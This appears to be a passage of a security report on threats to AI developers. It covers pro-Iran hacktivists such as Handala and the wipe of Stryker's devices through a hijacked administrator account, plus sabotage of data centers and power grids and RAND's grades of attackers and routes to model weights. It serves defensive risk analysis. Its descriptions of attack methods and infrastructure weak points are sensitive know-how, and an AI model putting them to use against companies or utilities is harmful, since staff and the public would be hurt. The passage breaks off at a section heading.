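The Iran war drew in far more groups. Reports described more than 60 coordinating on Telegram, and SOCRadar says it lists more than 70 pro-Iran groups. One of them, Cyber Islamic Resistance, opened a joint "Electronic Operations Room" on March 1, the day after the first American and Israeli strikes. Russian groups joined two days later. SOCRadar counted 368 incidents between March 7 and 9, half of them against Israel.

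These totals make the coalition look bigger than it was. SOCRadar's list includes the Tunisian group Hider_Nex twice, and it appears to count FAD Team and Fatimiyoun Cyber Team separately, although DomainTools' *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) treats them as one group with two names. On March 11, another group, NetStrike, opened its channel, formed an alliance, claimed an attack on an Israeli radio station and went quiet until the following week. The coalition's members also had disagreements. A Kurdish group left on March 24 and published the names of six Kurdish fighters killed in Iranian strikes.

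#### The claim against Copilot

On March 17 SOCRadar logged claims by three groups, 313 Team, Anti-Zionist Cyber Group and Keymous Plus, that they had targeted Microsoft 365, Outlook and Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. There had certainly been an outage. From March 16 some people could not open Copilot's web sign-in page but could still use Copilot through Microsoft's apps, according to the University of Memphis' *Some users may be unable to access Office.com or Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026). IsDown's *Outage in Microsoft 365* (2026), a machine-written summary, says Copilot's web versions recovered after about four and a half hours.

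Microsoft first said that part of its cloud was not processing traffic efficiently. Its final explanation, relayed in UCC's *Microsoft365* (2026), was that a high volume of traffic had slowed users' requests, with no mention of an attack. Either hostile traffic or ordinary heavy Monday use of badly configured servers would fit this explanation.

The evidence 313 Team posts does little to support its claims. Later that month it took credit for trouble at the social network X by posting a screenshot from Downdetector, a site where users report outages. By the times given in Johnson's *Pro-Iran hackers claim to have hit X*, the post came 22 minutes after the reports jumped, which is long enough to notice an outage and take credit for it. The screenshot shows that users were having problems, which anyone could see, but not who caused them. The Copilot claim may be true, but the public evidence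 would look the same if 313 Team had only been watching.

An outage at OpenAI on July 23, 2026 shows how easily people could mistake an accidental failure for an attack. ChatGPT and other services had elevated errors for much of the day. That same day, PressTV's *Handala warns of expanded cyber campaign against US critical infrastructure* (2026) carried a pro-Iranian group's threat against American industrial systems. But nobody had attacked OpenAI, which traced the outage to failed network maintenance at an infrastructure provider. Service had begun to recover when the provider's automatic denial-of-service protection caused a second wave of disruption, which prolonged the outage.

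There seems to be no verified case of a hacktivist or front group attacking an AI developer during the 2026 war. The closest case may be a four-hour outage of Amazon's Saudi shopping site on April 1, the day the Revolutionary Guards' threat against American technology companies took effect. 313 Team claimed responsibility, and SOCRadar (2026) reports that a connection-testing service confirmed the site was down. Taking a shopping site offline doesn't show that the group could disrupt Amazon's cloud.

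### The attack on Stryker

Early on March 11, 2026, attackers began erasing laptops and phones at Stryker, a Michigan company with about 56,000 employees that makes surgical equipment, hospital beds and joint replacements. *Attack on Stryker’s Microsoft environment wiped employee devices without malware* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the attackers took over an administrator's account and used Stryker's own device management system to send the wipe command. They did not need to write a program that could spread from machine to machine, because the system was already connected to the company's devices and could wipe them all.

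A group called Handala claimed the attack. Workers reported seeing its logo on login pages, and some lost everything on personal phones they had connected to the company's systems. Zero Day's *Iranian Hacktivists Strike Medical Device Maker Stryker in "Severe" Attack* reports that Handala described the attack partly as revenge for the bombing of the Iranian girls' school. Stryker supplied medical equipment to the US military under a contract extended in 2025 in a $450 million deal, but it had made no weapon used in the bombing. It shares its name with another company's armored vehicle, though there is no evidence that Handala confused the two.

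The attack stopped Stryker's ordering, shipping and manufacturing for weeks, until the company restored operations in the first week of April. Its sales grew 2.6% in the first quarter, after growing at least 10% in every quarter of the previous year. An analyst quoted by MedTech Dive estimated that sales fell about $317 million short of forecasts, though the company expected to make up some of the lost sales later in the year. Hospitals also had to postpone some surgeries, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Stryker takes temporary financial hit from cyberattack*.

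#### Checking Handala's numbers

Handala's announcement contained several claims, and they turned out to be true to different degrees.

| Handala's claim | Later evidence |
|---|---|
| It attacked Stryker | Stryker confirmed an attack; workers saw Handala's logo on its systems |
| It wiped more than 200,000 servers, phones and other systems | Nearly 80,000 devices, according to one unnamed source; 40,000 laptops, according to the chief executive |
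| It stole 50 terabytes of data | Investigators found no indication that it took any |

The device counts may differ partly because they include different kinds of device. The chief executive, Kevin Lobo, counted 40,000 laptops. The figure of nearly 80,000 is for devices of all kinds, so it could consist of those laptops and about as many phones and tablets. Handala also counted servers, which might explain a small part of the gap but probably not another 120,000 machines.

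As a rough check, Handala's figure works out to about 3.6 wiped machines for each of Stryker's 56,000 employees, and the lower figure to about 1.4. The lower figure is easier to believe for a company where many people have a laptop and a phone but factory workers may have neither.

The sources also differ in how much they risk by being wrong. Handala gets more attention by claiming a bigger number and loses nothing if it is wrong. Lobo was speaking to investors, who can sue a company that misleads them. The unnamed source who spoke to the news site BleepingComputer risked little, so the figure of nearly 80,000 is still uncertain. The best evidence would be the device-management system's records, which should show each command to erase a device and whether it was carried out.

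Handala's claim to have stolen 50 terabytes of data can be tested in a similar way. Copying that much over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take more than four and a half days of continuous transfer. A faster connection would shorten that, but such a large transfer would normally leave traces in network records. Paubox reports that investigators found no indication of a theft. That doesn't prove nothing was stolen, because attackers can delete records, but Handala would have to produce a lot of files to make its claim credible.

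Like Fireworks AI, Stryker had to correct an early statement, which said that the attackers had used no malware. Twelve days after the attack, the company told investors in its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) that the attackers had used a malicious file to run commands and hide their activity, though the file could not spread.

The sample files Handala publishes are no more conclusive than the totals it claims. In September 2025 it claimed to have taken 379 gigabytes from Spacecom, an Israeli satellite operator. Khaberni, an Arabic-language news site, reports that Cybernews journalists examined a sample and found the documents did not appear sensitive, although a criminal could use them to deceive the company's staff. DomainTools warns that a leaked sample "does not prove current access". A company named in such a claim should ask whether the files are real, how old they are, and whether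 they came from its own systems or a supplier's.

#### What the case means for an AI company

An AI developer also issues laptops and phones and manages them from one place, so an intruder with the right account could do the same thing there. Stryker says its medical products were safe because the attack was confined to its internal corporate systems. Similarly, ChatGPT or Claude could stay online while the staff who maintain it had no working computers, as long as the account that controls the laptops cannot also control the servers that run the models. If the same administrator accounts control both, one stolen login could do much more damage than it did at Stryker.

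The Stryker case is weaker evidence about whether Handala could steal or destroy model weights, because the group erased office devices and, as far as investigators know, took no data. The case is also little help in estimating how likely an AI developer is to be next, because Handala has presumably failed to get into many companies that it never mentioned, and outsiders can't count those failures. But the case does show that a company can suffer a wartime attack because it sells medical supplies, so an AI developer that sells a military only office software shouldn't expect attackers to spare it.

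### Who runs Handala?

Handala presents itself as a pro-Palestinian group of volunteers. Long before the Stryker attack, security researchers thought it was a cover for Void Manticore, a hacking unit they believe works for Iran's Ministry of Intelligence and Security, according to SecurityWeek.

The US government said the same on March 19, 2026, when it seized four web addresses that it said belonged to the ministry. The Justice Department reports that the FBI linked them through shared sites for leaked data, Iranian internet addresses and common methods. Two of them belonged to Handala. Another had carried claims of thefts from the Albanian government in 2022, more than a year before Handala appeared. If the same people ran all four, Handala is one of several names for an older operation, not a spontaneous response to the war in Gaza.

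This evidence is strong but not conclusive. A court approved the seizure without a trial, and JNS notes that the FBI's supporting statement is heavily redacted. In July, DomainTools still described Handala's formal place in any chain of command as unconfirmed. The public evidence is also stronger on who runs the websites than on who broke into Stryker. The logo on the login pages helps connect the two, because only someone inside Stryker's systems could have put it there. Private researchers and the FBI reached the same conclusion, so Iran's intelligence ministry very likely controls Handala.

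#### Doxxing and threats

Handala also targets individuals. By March 9 it had posted names and sensitive personal details of about 190 people it associated with the Israeli military or government. It told them it knew where they lived, and in another post it urged supporters to "respond" to the people it had named. The Justice Department says someone using the group's email account also threatened two critics of Iran with death, claimed to have given their addresses to a Mexican drug cartel, and offered $250,000 for killing them. Nothing the department has published shows that the cartel agreed to this or knew about it.

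Such a threat can do harm even if it is a bluff. The recipients may have to move house, and they can't rule out that a stranger will act on the post. A front group can publish a list with little effort and without having anyone near the people on it. The same method would work against an AI developer's staff, whose names and jobs are often easy to find online. DomainTools reports that another pro-Iran group, Cyber Isnaad Front, has published lists of people connected to critical industries.

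### From tolerance to direction

DomainTools says that Iran's links to the groups probably vary from tolerance to direction. It is useful to treat these as grades.

| Grade | What the state does | What a target might expect |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance | Knows about the group and leaves it alone | Cheap attacks that follow the news and fade |
| Encouragement | Praises the group or publicizes its attacks | The same, with surges after official statements |
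| Support | Provides money, tools, information or cover | More skill than the group has shown before |
| Direction | Gives the group orders or runs it | Attacks timed to suit the state, perhaps after months of quiet preparation |

State tolerance is the hardest grade to detect from outside. Iran's internet blackout offers one clue. SOCRadar reports that connectivity stayed below 1% of its prewar level for weeks, so a group that kept posting from inside Iran almost certainly had official permission to be online. This inference doesn't apply to groups in Iraq, Malaysia or Tunisia.

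Iranian media with ties to the state encourage these groups publicly. GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, reports that the Tasnim news agency, which is affiliated with the Revolutionary Guards, amplified a senior cleric's religious backing in the first week of the war. PressTV, an Iranian state broadcaster, calls Handala "heroic". Such praise alone doesn't show that Iran controls a group, because states also praise groups they have no ties to for attacking their enemies.

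An earlier series of attacks from Iraq looks more like Iranian support than direction. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, traced the main Telegram account that claimed the attacks to a media outlet of Iran-backed militias. The militias had already used invented group names to claim physical attacks without exposing the people responsible. Iran was two steps away from the hackers, because it backed the militias and they provided the publicity. If the Justice Department is right, Handala is the clearest case of Iranian direction.

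Volunteers are less active when they have other commitments. SOCRadar saw activity drop sharply on March 20, when the Muslim festival of Eid al-Fitr and the Persian new year fell on the same day. Handala, however, was working to get its website back online. A company facing loosely connected volunteers can expect attacks to peak after a bombing and then decline, but a ministry may keep working through a holiday or a ceasefire.

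**Deterrence.** Arrests seem to have stopped Anonymous Sudan. CrowdStrike dates its attacks from January 2023 to March 2024, and The Record cites a report that both brothers were arrested that month. Handala's site was running again a day after the U.S. seized its domains, according to CP24's *Iran-linked hackers restore website after U.S. seizes domains* (2026). Israel National News' *Commander of Handala hacker group eliminated* (2026) reported the commander's killing in June, and four weeks later the group was threatening American industrial systems. A ministry that backs a group can replace its website and probably its commander, so a government that wants the attacks to stop has to put pressure on the state as well as the group.

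Many insurance policies exclude war, and some exclude certain state-backed cyberattacks. Since 2023 the insurance market Lloyd's of London has required standalone cyber policies sold there to exclude state-backed attacks serious enough to impair a country's ability to function. An attack on one company would probably fall short of that, but an insurer might argue that an attack by a government ministry during a war is part of the war. The drug company Merck had a similar dispute with its insurers over damage from NotPetya, malware that the US government blamed on Russia's military. In 2023 a New Jersey appeals court ruled that the warlike-acts exclusion in Merck's property policies did not apply. Insurers have since tightened their wording, so an AI company should find out before an attack who decides whether a state was responsible and what evidence they need.

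The hackers commit a crime whatever the state's role. Whether the state is also responsible depends mostly on how much control it had. International law usually holds a state responsible for private people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. Providing money and weapons may not be enough. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that financing, training and equipping the Contra rebels in Nicaragua did not make the United States responsible for everything they did. A state that knowingly lets people attack others from its territory can break a separate duty to prevent such attacks.

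A state can also become responsible for what a group does by approving of it, if the approval goes far enough. In 1980 the same court ruled that Iran had become responsible for the students' occupation of the American embassy in Tehran because Iran's leaders endorsed the occupation and decided to continue it. A television channel calling hackers heroic falls well short of that.

### Many small attacks and a few serious ones

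DomainTools found that most pro-Iran activity was technically simple, and that exaggerated claims were more common than verified advanced intrusions. SOCRadar found a similar pattern the year before, during the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran. It recorded more than 600 claimed attacks in 15 days and judged many of them exaggerated or duplicated. ENISA's figures for Europe are consistent with these findings.

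However, the average attack is a poor guide to the total damage. If 1,000 denial-of-service attacks each cost the victim $20,000 in staff time and lost business, the total would be $20 million, about a sixteenth of the amount by which Stryker's sales missed forecasts. A security team that judged the threat by counting attacks would spend nearly all its money on stopping denial-of-service attacks and almost none on protecting the kind of administrator accounts that made the Stryker attack possible.

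The December 2023 attack on Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, is another exception. It cut off service for millions of people. A supposed hacktivist group called Solntsepyok claimed the attack. Ukraine's security service blamed Sandworm, a Russian military hacking unit, and said the attackers had wiped thousands of virtual servers. Kyivstar is a closer parallel to a compute provider than Stryker is, because the attackers damaged the systems that delivered its service.

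States probably ran both of these groups, which suggests, as a rough rule, that serious destruction usually comes from state-directed groups, while others mostly cause a nuisance. But the most dangerous intruders may not announce themselves. SOCRadar reports that MuddyWater, an Iranian state hacking group, had planted hidden access in an American bank, an airport and firms close to the defense industry before the war began.

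### Since the April ceasefire

The attacks continued after the ceasefire. In May, 313 Team claimed a denial-of-service campaign against Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, an operating system that runs on many cloud servers. DomainTools reports that the campaign affected Ubuntu's website, some of its software repositories and systems involved in security updates. The group said it had used a rented attack service.

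This is the most relevant case for AI companies since the ceasefire, although the attack didn't target an AI developer. Many developers and compute providers use Ubuntu, and a customer that couldn't get a security update would have to leave a known flaw unpatched for longer. The attack is an exception to the rough rule about states, because it required little skill and no evidence of state direction has emerged. 313 Team caused a lot of disruption with a simple method by choosing a supplier that thousands of other companies depend on. Keeping a local copy of essential software and updates would protect a company from most of the effects.

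Handala has continued to make claims, mainly against Israel. In October it claimed to have taken 150 gigabytes of confidential court and police recordings through a supply-chain compromise of a system built by Malam, an Israeli technology company. Yeni Safak's *Iranian group Handala claims theft of 150GB of Israeli data* reports that neither Malam nor the Israeli authorities had immediately commented. Handala put files online for anyone to download, which makes this claim easier to check than most, but publishing the files doesn't show how the group obtained them.

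No attack as large as the one on Stryker has become public since the ceasefire. Handala may have lost people or access, Iran may not want to provoke the United States again, or another attack may be in preparation. Public evidence isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Stryker was still working through its backlog of orders when it reported second-quarter results, according to MedTech Dive.

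In November a group using Handala's name switched from Telegram messages to printed leaflets, which it left in mailboxes around Tel Aviv. The leaflets warned that Israel would lose its power stations and water plants if it attacked energy sites belonging to Iran and its allies. The Times of Israel's *Group claiming to be Iran-linked Handala takes responsibility for distributing flyers* (2026) reports that the group claimed to have distributed hundreds of thousands of leaflets and supplied several dozen photographs of mailboxes, many showing residents' names. The photographs show only that some leaflets were delivered.

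## How exposed are data centers and their power supplies to sabotage?

Saboteurs have so far had little success against data centers themselves. They have done much more harm to the electricity grid, where most of those affected were ordinary households. Handala threatened power stations in leaflets, but no damage resulted. Other people have set fire to power cables, and a man in Arizona is awaiting trial over an explosion at a substation that supplies data centers. A company that trains its models at one very large site is probably more exposed than one that rents space in many, because it may have nowhere else to train them.

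### What keeps a data center running

A data center needs electricity, cooling, cables to outside networks, and a few people to look after it. Most operators have a backup for each.

| Part | What usually takes over | How long that typically lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | Batteries, then diesel generators | Minutes on batteries; often a day or two on stored fuel, longer with deliveries |
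| Cooling | Spare pumps and chillers on backup power | As long as the backup power; without any cooling, chips must shut down within minutes |
| Network links | Cables that follow another route | Indefinitely, if the routes really are separate |
| Staff | Other shifts, and remote control from elsewhere | Days, unless something needs repair by hand |

Batteries mainly power the data center for the short time it takes the generators to start. The generators can then run for as long as trucks can deliver fuel, so in a long blackout the data center depends on the roads and its fuel supplier as much as on its own equipment.

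Neighbors often dislike the backup equipment. KJZZ's *Mayes says she'll explore nuisance law* (2026) describes a town hall in Mesa, Arizona, where residents complained about noise from a data center under construction and pollution from its many diesel generators. The state's attorney general told them her office would look into a nuisance lawsuit. This opposition is lawful, and the generators residents complained about would keep the site running after an attack on the grid.

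### Why a training site is harder to replace

Answering questions is easy to divide among sites. If one site fails, another that holds the model weights and has spare chips can answer the next question. Training a large model is closer to a single calculation, in which tens of thousands of chips each work on a part and constantly exchange results. The links between them are so fast that the chips usually have to be close together. When some chips stop, the others have to wait.

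A short power cut does little harm because developers regularly save checkpoints. If a developer saves one every hour, a sudden failure destroys half an hour of work on average. A long cut does more harm because the chips sit idle. If a site has 100,000 chips, each worth $2 an hour (both numbers are invented), it loses $200,000 for every idle hour and $4.8 million for every idle day, plus the cost of releasing a model late.

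The developer could move its last checkpoint to another site, but if it had lost a 3-gigawatt site, it couldn't rent a substitute the following week. KJZZ's *Arizona utilities scramble to keep up* (2026) reports that a proposed AI data center near Eloy, since rejected, would have drawn that much at its peak, enough for 2.4 million homes. On July 24, 2026, customers of Salt River Project, one of the state's main utilities, used 9,072 of its roughly 10,000 megawatts. That left about 930 megawatts, less than a third of what the Eloy site would have needed. Another Arizona utility took about 140 years to reach a peak of 9 gigawatts and now wants to add 8 more by 2031.

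Backing up a 3-gigawatt load would take 1,000 diesel generators of 3 megawatts each, so an operator might reasonably protect only the cooling, storage and network equipment and let the training chips stop. Repairs can take years if a large transformer needs replacing and the utility has no spare, because manufacturers build these transformers to order.

Some developers now spread a training run over several sites, so they don't lose everything if one site drops out, although the run may still slow down or pause.

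### Attacks on sites and substations

The best-documented American plot against a data center was unrelated to AI. In early 2021, Seth Pendley, a Texan, decided to blow up an Amazon data center in Virginia. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Sentenced to 10 Years for Plotting to Attack Data Centers*, he described the plan to a confidential source, who introduced him to an undercover FBI employee posing as an explosives supplier. The employee gave him inert devices. Pendley pleaded guilty in June 2021, and a judge sentenced him to 10 years in prison.

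In recorded conversations, he said he wanted to provoke "the oligarchy" into a reaction that would turn Americans against what he saw as a dictatorship. He also believed the FBI and the CIA used the servers. He had hoped to "kill off about 70% of the internet", but destroying one building could not have done that, because Amazon runs many data centers and is only one of several large cloud companies. The case is good evidence that he wanted to bomb a data center, but his only known source of explosives was the FBI, so it is weak evidence that he could have done it.

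On June 21, 2026, an explosion and fire damaged a Salt River Project substation in Mesa, Arizona, that supplies data centers. Prosecutors accuse Xander McLendon, 23, of entering the fenced site and causing the explosion while trying to install an explosive device. KJZZ's *AZ man faces 5 felony charges* reports that he was burned and called 911 himself. A grand jury has indicted him on charges that include arson, burglary, weapons misconduct and criminal damage. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Man accused of causing explosion at Mesa SRP substation* puts the damage at $148,000 and reports that he is in custody on a $1 million bond, with his trial due to begin on March 10, 2027.

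According to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Suspect electrocuted while tampering with Mesa utility substation, police say*, police initially said that someone had been electrocuted while tampering with equipment and that they did not know the motive. The utility reported no power outages. The prosecutors' announcement five months later gave no motive either. The only public link to AI is what the substation supplies, and that isn't enough to call this an anti-AI attack, though a trial may settle the question.

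During Nepal's 2025 protests, demonstrators set fire to a data center in Kathmandu and disrupted internet access across the country, according to The Soufan Center's *As Data Centers Proliferate, Anti-AI Resistance Has the Potential to Turn Violent* (2025). This was probably the most damaging non-state attack on a data center outside the United States. It wasn't an AI data center, and the protesters were complaining about corruption and unemployment. A small country with few large sites may lose far more from one fire than the United States would.

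Other recent cases caused less disruption. The activists who occupied Microsoft's building site in Amsterdam damaged a facility that wasn't yet running. The Starlink station near Warsaw kept working after the September 2026 arson, over which Turkish police have since made 85 arrests, according to DCD's *Turkish police make 85 arrests over last month's arson attack*.

### Germany's power cables

Saboteurs in Germany have repeatedly attacked the electricity supply, and some of them have named AI as a reason. The best known use the name Vulkangruppe ("volcano group"). Belousova, Strompen and Vieltorf report in *Anschlag auf Stromnetz in Berlin* that by 2024 the authorities knew of eleven cases claimed under such names since 2011. One was a 2018 fire that cut off about 6,500 homes and 400 firms for several hours.

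On January 3, 2026, an arson attack on cables in southwest Berlin cut power to about 45,000 households and 2,200 businesses. Engineers reconnected about 10,000 of the households within a day, but most had to wait until January 7. Computer Weekly's *Berlin anarchists cite AI in attack on key energy infrastructure* describes the blackout as reportedly the city's longest since the Second World War. The Vulkangruppe claimed the attack in a letter that police considered credible because it contained details of the scene that an outsider was unlikely to know.

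The group said its main target was the fossil fuel economy, and it named a gas power station. It also complained about AI's energy use and called on others to sabotage data centers and the chip industry. AI was therefore one motive among several. Hospitals and schools ran on emergency generators, and none of the reports mentions a data center going offline. The group apologized to poorer residents and later wrote that it would have chosen a warmer season had it known the consequences.

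A data center in the area with two days of generator fuel would have needed deliveries to keep running through those four days, but it would still have fared much better than neighbors without backup power.

It isn't clear that the Vulkangruppe is one group. *»Vulkangruppe« vs. »Vulkangruppe«* (Tassev) follows rival letters that appeared online within days. People who said they were the original group of 2011 disowned the attack and wrote that they had opposed military deployments and arms exports, never basic services. Others answered that the name now belonged to a whole movement. Anyone can sign a letter, so the attacks attributed to the Vulkangruppe may be the work of separate people who admire each other's actions. In July 2026 German media reported that federal police had identified suspects in the January attack, according to *Tatverdächtige identifiziert* (Mandurino, 2026).

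The clearest German case of an attack on technology companies through their power supply came four months before that blackout. On September 9, 2025, a fire destroyed high-voltage cables in southeast Berlin. The people who claimed responsibility wrote that their target was the Adlershof technology park and its firms and research institutes in fields such as IT, robotics, space and arms. dpa-AFX's *Anschlag auf Strom in Adlershof* reports that about 50,000 households and 2,000 businesses lost power. Many of those businesses presumably had no connection with the park. Mandurino's report puts the damage at up to €70 million. A year later investigators had four suspects, who were fighting in court to stop the police from examining their phones.

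The motive for sabotage is easy to get wrong. When a series of attacks on power lines began in early September 2026, senior officials in two German states said they could not rule out foreign powers, according to Associated Press' *Police arrest suspect in Germany power grid attacks after dayslong search* (2026). About a week later, police arrested a 48-year-old man. ZDFheute's *Sabotage des Stromnetzes* reports that investigators think he acted alone, that the attacks took place near coal power stations and shut down some of their generating units, and that no members of the public were harmed. The interior minister said the motive was very probably climate terrorism. No court has ruled on the allegations, but if they are true, one person was able to attack sites in three states.

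Then in October a previously unknown group, Kinder des Zorns ("children of wrath"), claimed an arson attack that probably caused a blackout in the Marzahn district of Berlin. Its letter claiming responsibility criticized capitalism, according to *Stromnetzsabotage in Berlin* (Steinmüller, 2026).

### How often does this happen?

In *From Earth Liberation to Accelerationism*, Humpal (2026) counted 194 attacks and foiled plots by American extremists between 1970 and mid-2025, or about three and a half a year. The targets were infrastructure or industrial and commercial sites connected with it.

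| Period | Environmental and animal-rights | Far-right, anti-government and accelerationist | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s | 3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 1980s | 17 | 3 | 2.0 |
| 1990s | 60 | 3 | 6.3 |
| 2000s | 45 | 1 | 4.6 |
| 2010s | 10 | 14 | 2.4 |
| 2020 to mid-2025 | 7 | 31 | 6.9 |

The recent rate is slightly above that of the 1990s, but the two aren't fully comparable because foiled plots are much better documented now. The change in who attacks probably matters more. The environmental extremists mostly chose targets connected with a particular complaint, such as timber offices and laboratories, and usually struck when the buildings were empty. Accelerationists, who want to hasten the collapse of society, prefer the electricity grid because its failure spreads, and they care less about whether people get hurt. A substation that feeds a data center could appeal to either group, though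 the count contains no evidence that one has.

Humpal also cites a much larger figure from the Department of Homeland Security, which counted 163 physical attacks on the grid in 2022 alone, up 77% in a year. Since his own count has 38 incidents of all kinds over five and a half years, most of those 163 can't have had a known ideological motive. Some were vandalism. Prosecutors said that two men accused of attacking substations near Tacoma, Washington, in December 2022 wanted to cut the power so they could burgle a business. Others remain unsolved, including the shootings that cut power to about 45,000 customers in Moore County, North Carolina, that same month. Many people suspect right-wing extremists, but nobody had been caught by March 2026.

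The United States has roughly 4,000 data centers, and the Virginia plot and the Mesa explosion are the only publicly known cases since 2021 in which someone allegedly tried to use explosives against a data center or its power supply. Over six years, that is a very low rate of one case per 12,000 data centers per year. This average hides big differences between sites, and it would understate future risk if people started copying such attacks.

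In Britain in 2020, arsonists attacked about 90 phone masts, mostly within a few months, after a false theory that 5G signals caused or spread COVID-19 circulated on social media. If the attacks were spread over three months, they averaged 30 a month, roughly 100 times the monthly average in Humpal's American count. Many of the masts didn't carry 5G. No organization planned the campaign. People saw videos of burning masts, and almost everyone had a mast nearby.

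Data centers are fewer, better guarded and harder to burn than phone masts, so a wave of attacks as large as the one on masts seems unlikely. The power equipment around them is more like the masts, because much of it is unattended. The Soufan Center found that online threats to sabotage data centers had multiplied over the year to November 2025, but threats are much easier to copy than attacks. Imitation seems most likely in Berlin, given how many people want to use the same name.

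### What happened when drones hit Amazon's data centers

Iran's attack on March 2, 2026 is the best available evidence of what happens when someone destroys part of a cloud provider's buildings. No activist cell could have carried it out, so it does not show what criminals or extremists can do.

FDD reports that Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates. The strikes damaged the structures and set off the fire suppression systems, and the water did further damage. Several of Amazon's core cloud services failed across the region. Emirates NBD and First Abu Dhabi Bank had trouble with their mobile apps and phone lines, and two payment companies and parts of Careem, a taxi and delivery service, went offline.

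Amazon groups its data centers into regions and divides each region into at least three separate zones, so that customers' services can keep running if one fails. This works well against a fire or a broken chiller, but much less well against an attacker who hits two buildings on the same day.

Late that month, drone activity caused another outage at Amazon's sites in Bahrain, and customers had to move their work to other regions. On April 1, missiles struck the headquarters of Bahrain's largest telecommunications company, which housed equipment for Amazon's cloud. A customer who had reacted to the first attack by moving from the Emirates to Bahrain would have had to move again within weeks. Moving farther away helped, but it is slow for a company with a lot of data, and banks may be legally required to keep some of their data in the country.

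FDD doesn't say when the damaged sites returned to full service, so the strikes are better evidence of what fails than of how long repairs take. Customers who had already copied their data to another continent could recover without waiting for the repairs.

### Three AI services fail on the same morning

On September 3, 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) gives each company's explanation. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said its compute center in Memphis had failed and apologized to its "impacted compute partners". Some of its services were disrupted for about three and a half hours. Anthropic blamed an infrastructure issue that ended by 9:16 a.m. Pacific time. OpenAI blamed a routing error that began around 7:43 a.m. It fixed the error 34 minutes later, but another period of errors followed.

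None of the companies reported an attack, and nobody has confirmed a common cause. Pure coincidence is possible but not very likely. If each service has trouble on one morning in 20, all three would have trouble on the same morning by chance once in 8,000 days, or about every 22 years. But if two of them fail for the same reason, the third will also have trouble that morning by chance one time in 20, so a mixture of shared cause and coincidence would be unsurprising. Users may also have made things worse by switching from a service that was down to one that was still up.

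SpaceXAI did confirm that other companies were relying on its Memphis site. Competing AI services can depend on the same building, and a customer who pays for two of them as a precaution may not know that they share it.

### The arithmetic of shared causes

Suppose Calder Fen Cloud, the invented compute provider, builds a third data center and promises its tenants that their services will keep running as long as one of the three works. In any given month each site has a 1% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail together is

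0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

or one in a million. Calder Fen's sales staff would be happy to put that in a brochure.

Now suppose there is also a 0.1% chance each month of something that stops all three at once. It might be damage to a power line that they share, a faulty software update, or a stolen administrator's login. The chance of total failure becomes

0.001 + (0.999 × 0.000001) ≈ 0.001001

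which is about one in 1,000, a thousand times worse than the brochure. The shared cause is ten times rarer than a failure at any single site, and yet it accounts for almost all the risk.

| What Calder Fen does next | Chance that all sites fail in a month |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 in 1,000 |
| Builds a fourth site that has the same shared cause | 1 in 1,000 |
| Halves each site's own chance of failing | 1 in 1,000 |
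| Halves the chance of the shared cause | 1 in 2,000 |

An engineer might need a few weeks to find out that all the sites depend on one power line, while a fourth data center might cost hundreds of millions of dollars and would hardly change the result.

Sabotage makes the assumption that failures are independent even less reliable, because a saboteur who is angry with the owner may attack three of its sites or look for the one thing they share. The plotters whom American authorities stopped in Baltimore in 2023 planned to attack five substations. Calder Fen can use years of records to estimate how often a chiller fails, but it has no such records for an attacker who has read the brochure.

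## How do security frameworks match attackers to defenses?

A company with no record of past attacks can still consider what resources a successful attack would require and which attackers have them. The best-known attempt to do this for AI companies is *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024). It lists the ways someone could steal a model's weights, grades attackers by their resources, estimates which grades could succeed with each method, and sets out how much protection a developer needs against each grade. It draws on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of whom worked at frontier AI companies. AI developers and regulators have since adopted much of its vocabulary.

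### Five grades of attacker

RAND calls the grades operational capacity levels, OC1 to OC5.

| Grade | People | Time | Budget | Head start | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited professional skill | Days | $1,000 | None | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Weeks | $10,000 | Personal tools | Lone professionals; good groups making little effort |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure | Well-known criminal gangs, well-funded terrorist groups, industrial spies |
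| OC3 (insider) | Usually one | Varies | Small | Access that comes with the job | Disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 specialists | A year | $10 million | State resources, such as legal cover and wiretaps | Leading state-sponsored groups |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists | Years | $1 billion | State access built up over decades | The top priorities of the strongest states |

The numbers are rough upper limits, so an operation with a $50,000 budget exceeds the OC2 limit and counts as OC3. RAND grades each operation rather than the group behind it. A ransomware gang that scans the internet for any company with an unpatched flaw is running an OC2 operation, but the same gang would be running an OC3 operation if ten of its members spent several months targeting one AI developer.

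Most hacktivists would be OC1 or OC2 if they tried to steal weights. Insiders are an odd fit alongside criminal gangs in OC3, since they have far less money and skill but much better access. RAND grouped them because defending against each costs about the same, though the defenses only partly overlap.

### Thirty-eight routes to the weights

RAND included a route if its researchers found evidence that someone had used it in a real attack, or if enough experts vouched for it.

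| Category | Routes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | 4 | Using a flaw that the victim hasn't patched |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Tricking someone out of a password |
| Undermining the access system | 4 | A hidden weakness in the login software |
| Bypassing the access system | 3 | Finding a less protected copy |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Imitating a model from its answers |
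| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Wiretaps |
| Physical access | 7 | An armed break-in |
| Supply chain | 3 | A vendor that holds sensitive information |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribery |

The experts then scored the feasibility of each route for each grade from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Each score roughly estimates how likely the most capable attackers in that grade are to succeed in a single operation using that route against an average technology company with only basic security. Some experts gave only ranges or comments, so RAND could not calculate an exact average and calls the result a "center of mass" of expert opinion. The experts agreed fairly well about OC1 to OC3 and about ordinary hacking, but much less about states, bribery and break-ins.

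Eight of the 38 routes scored 1 for every attacker up to OC3 but scored higher for states. A company worried only about criminals and insiders could set those eight aside, but it would still have to consider up to 30 others.

### Five levels of protection

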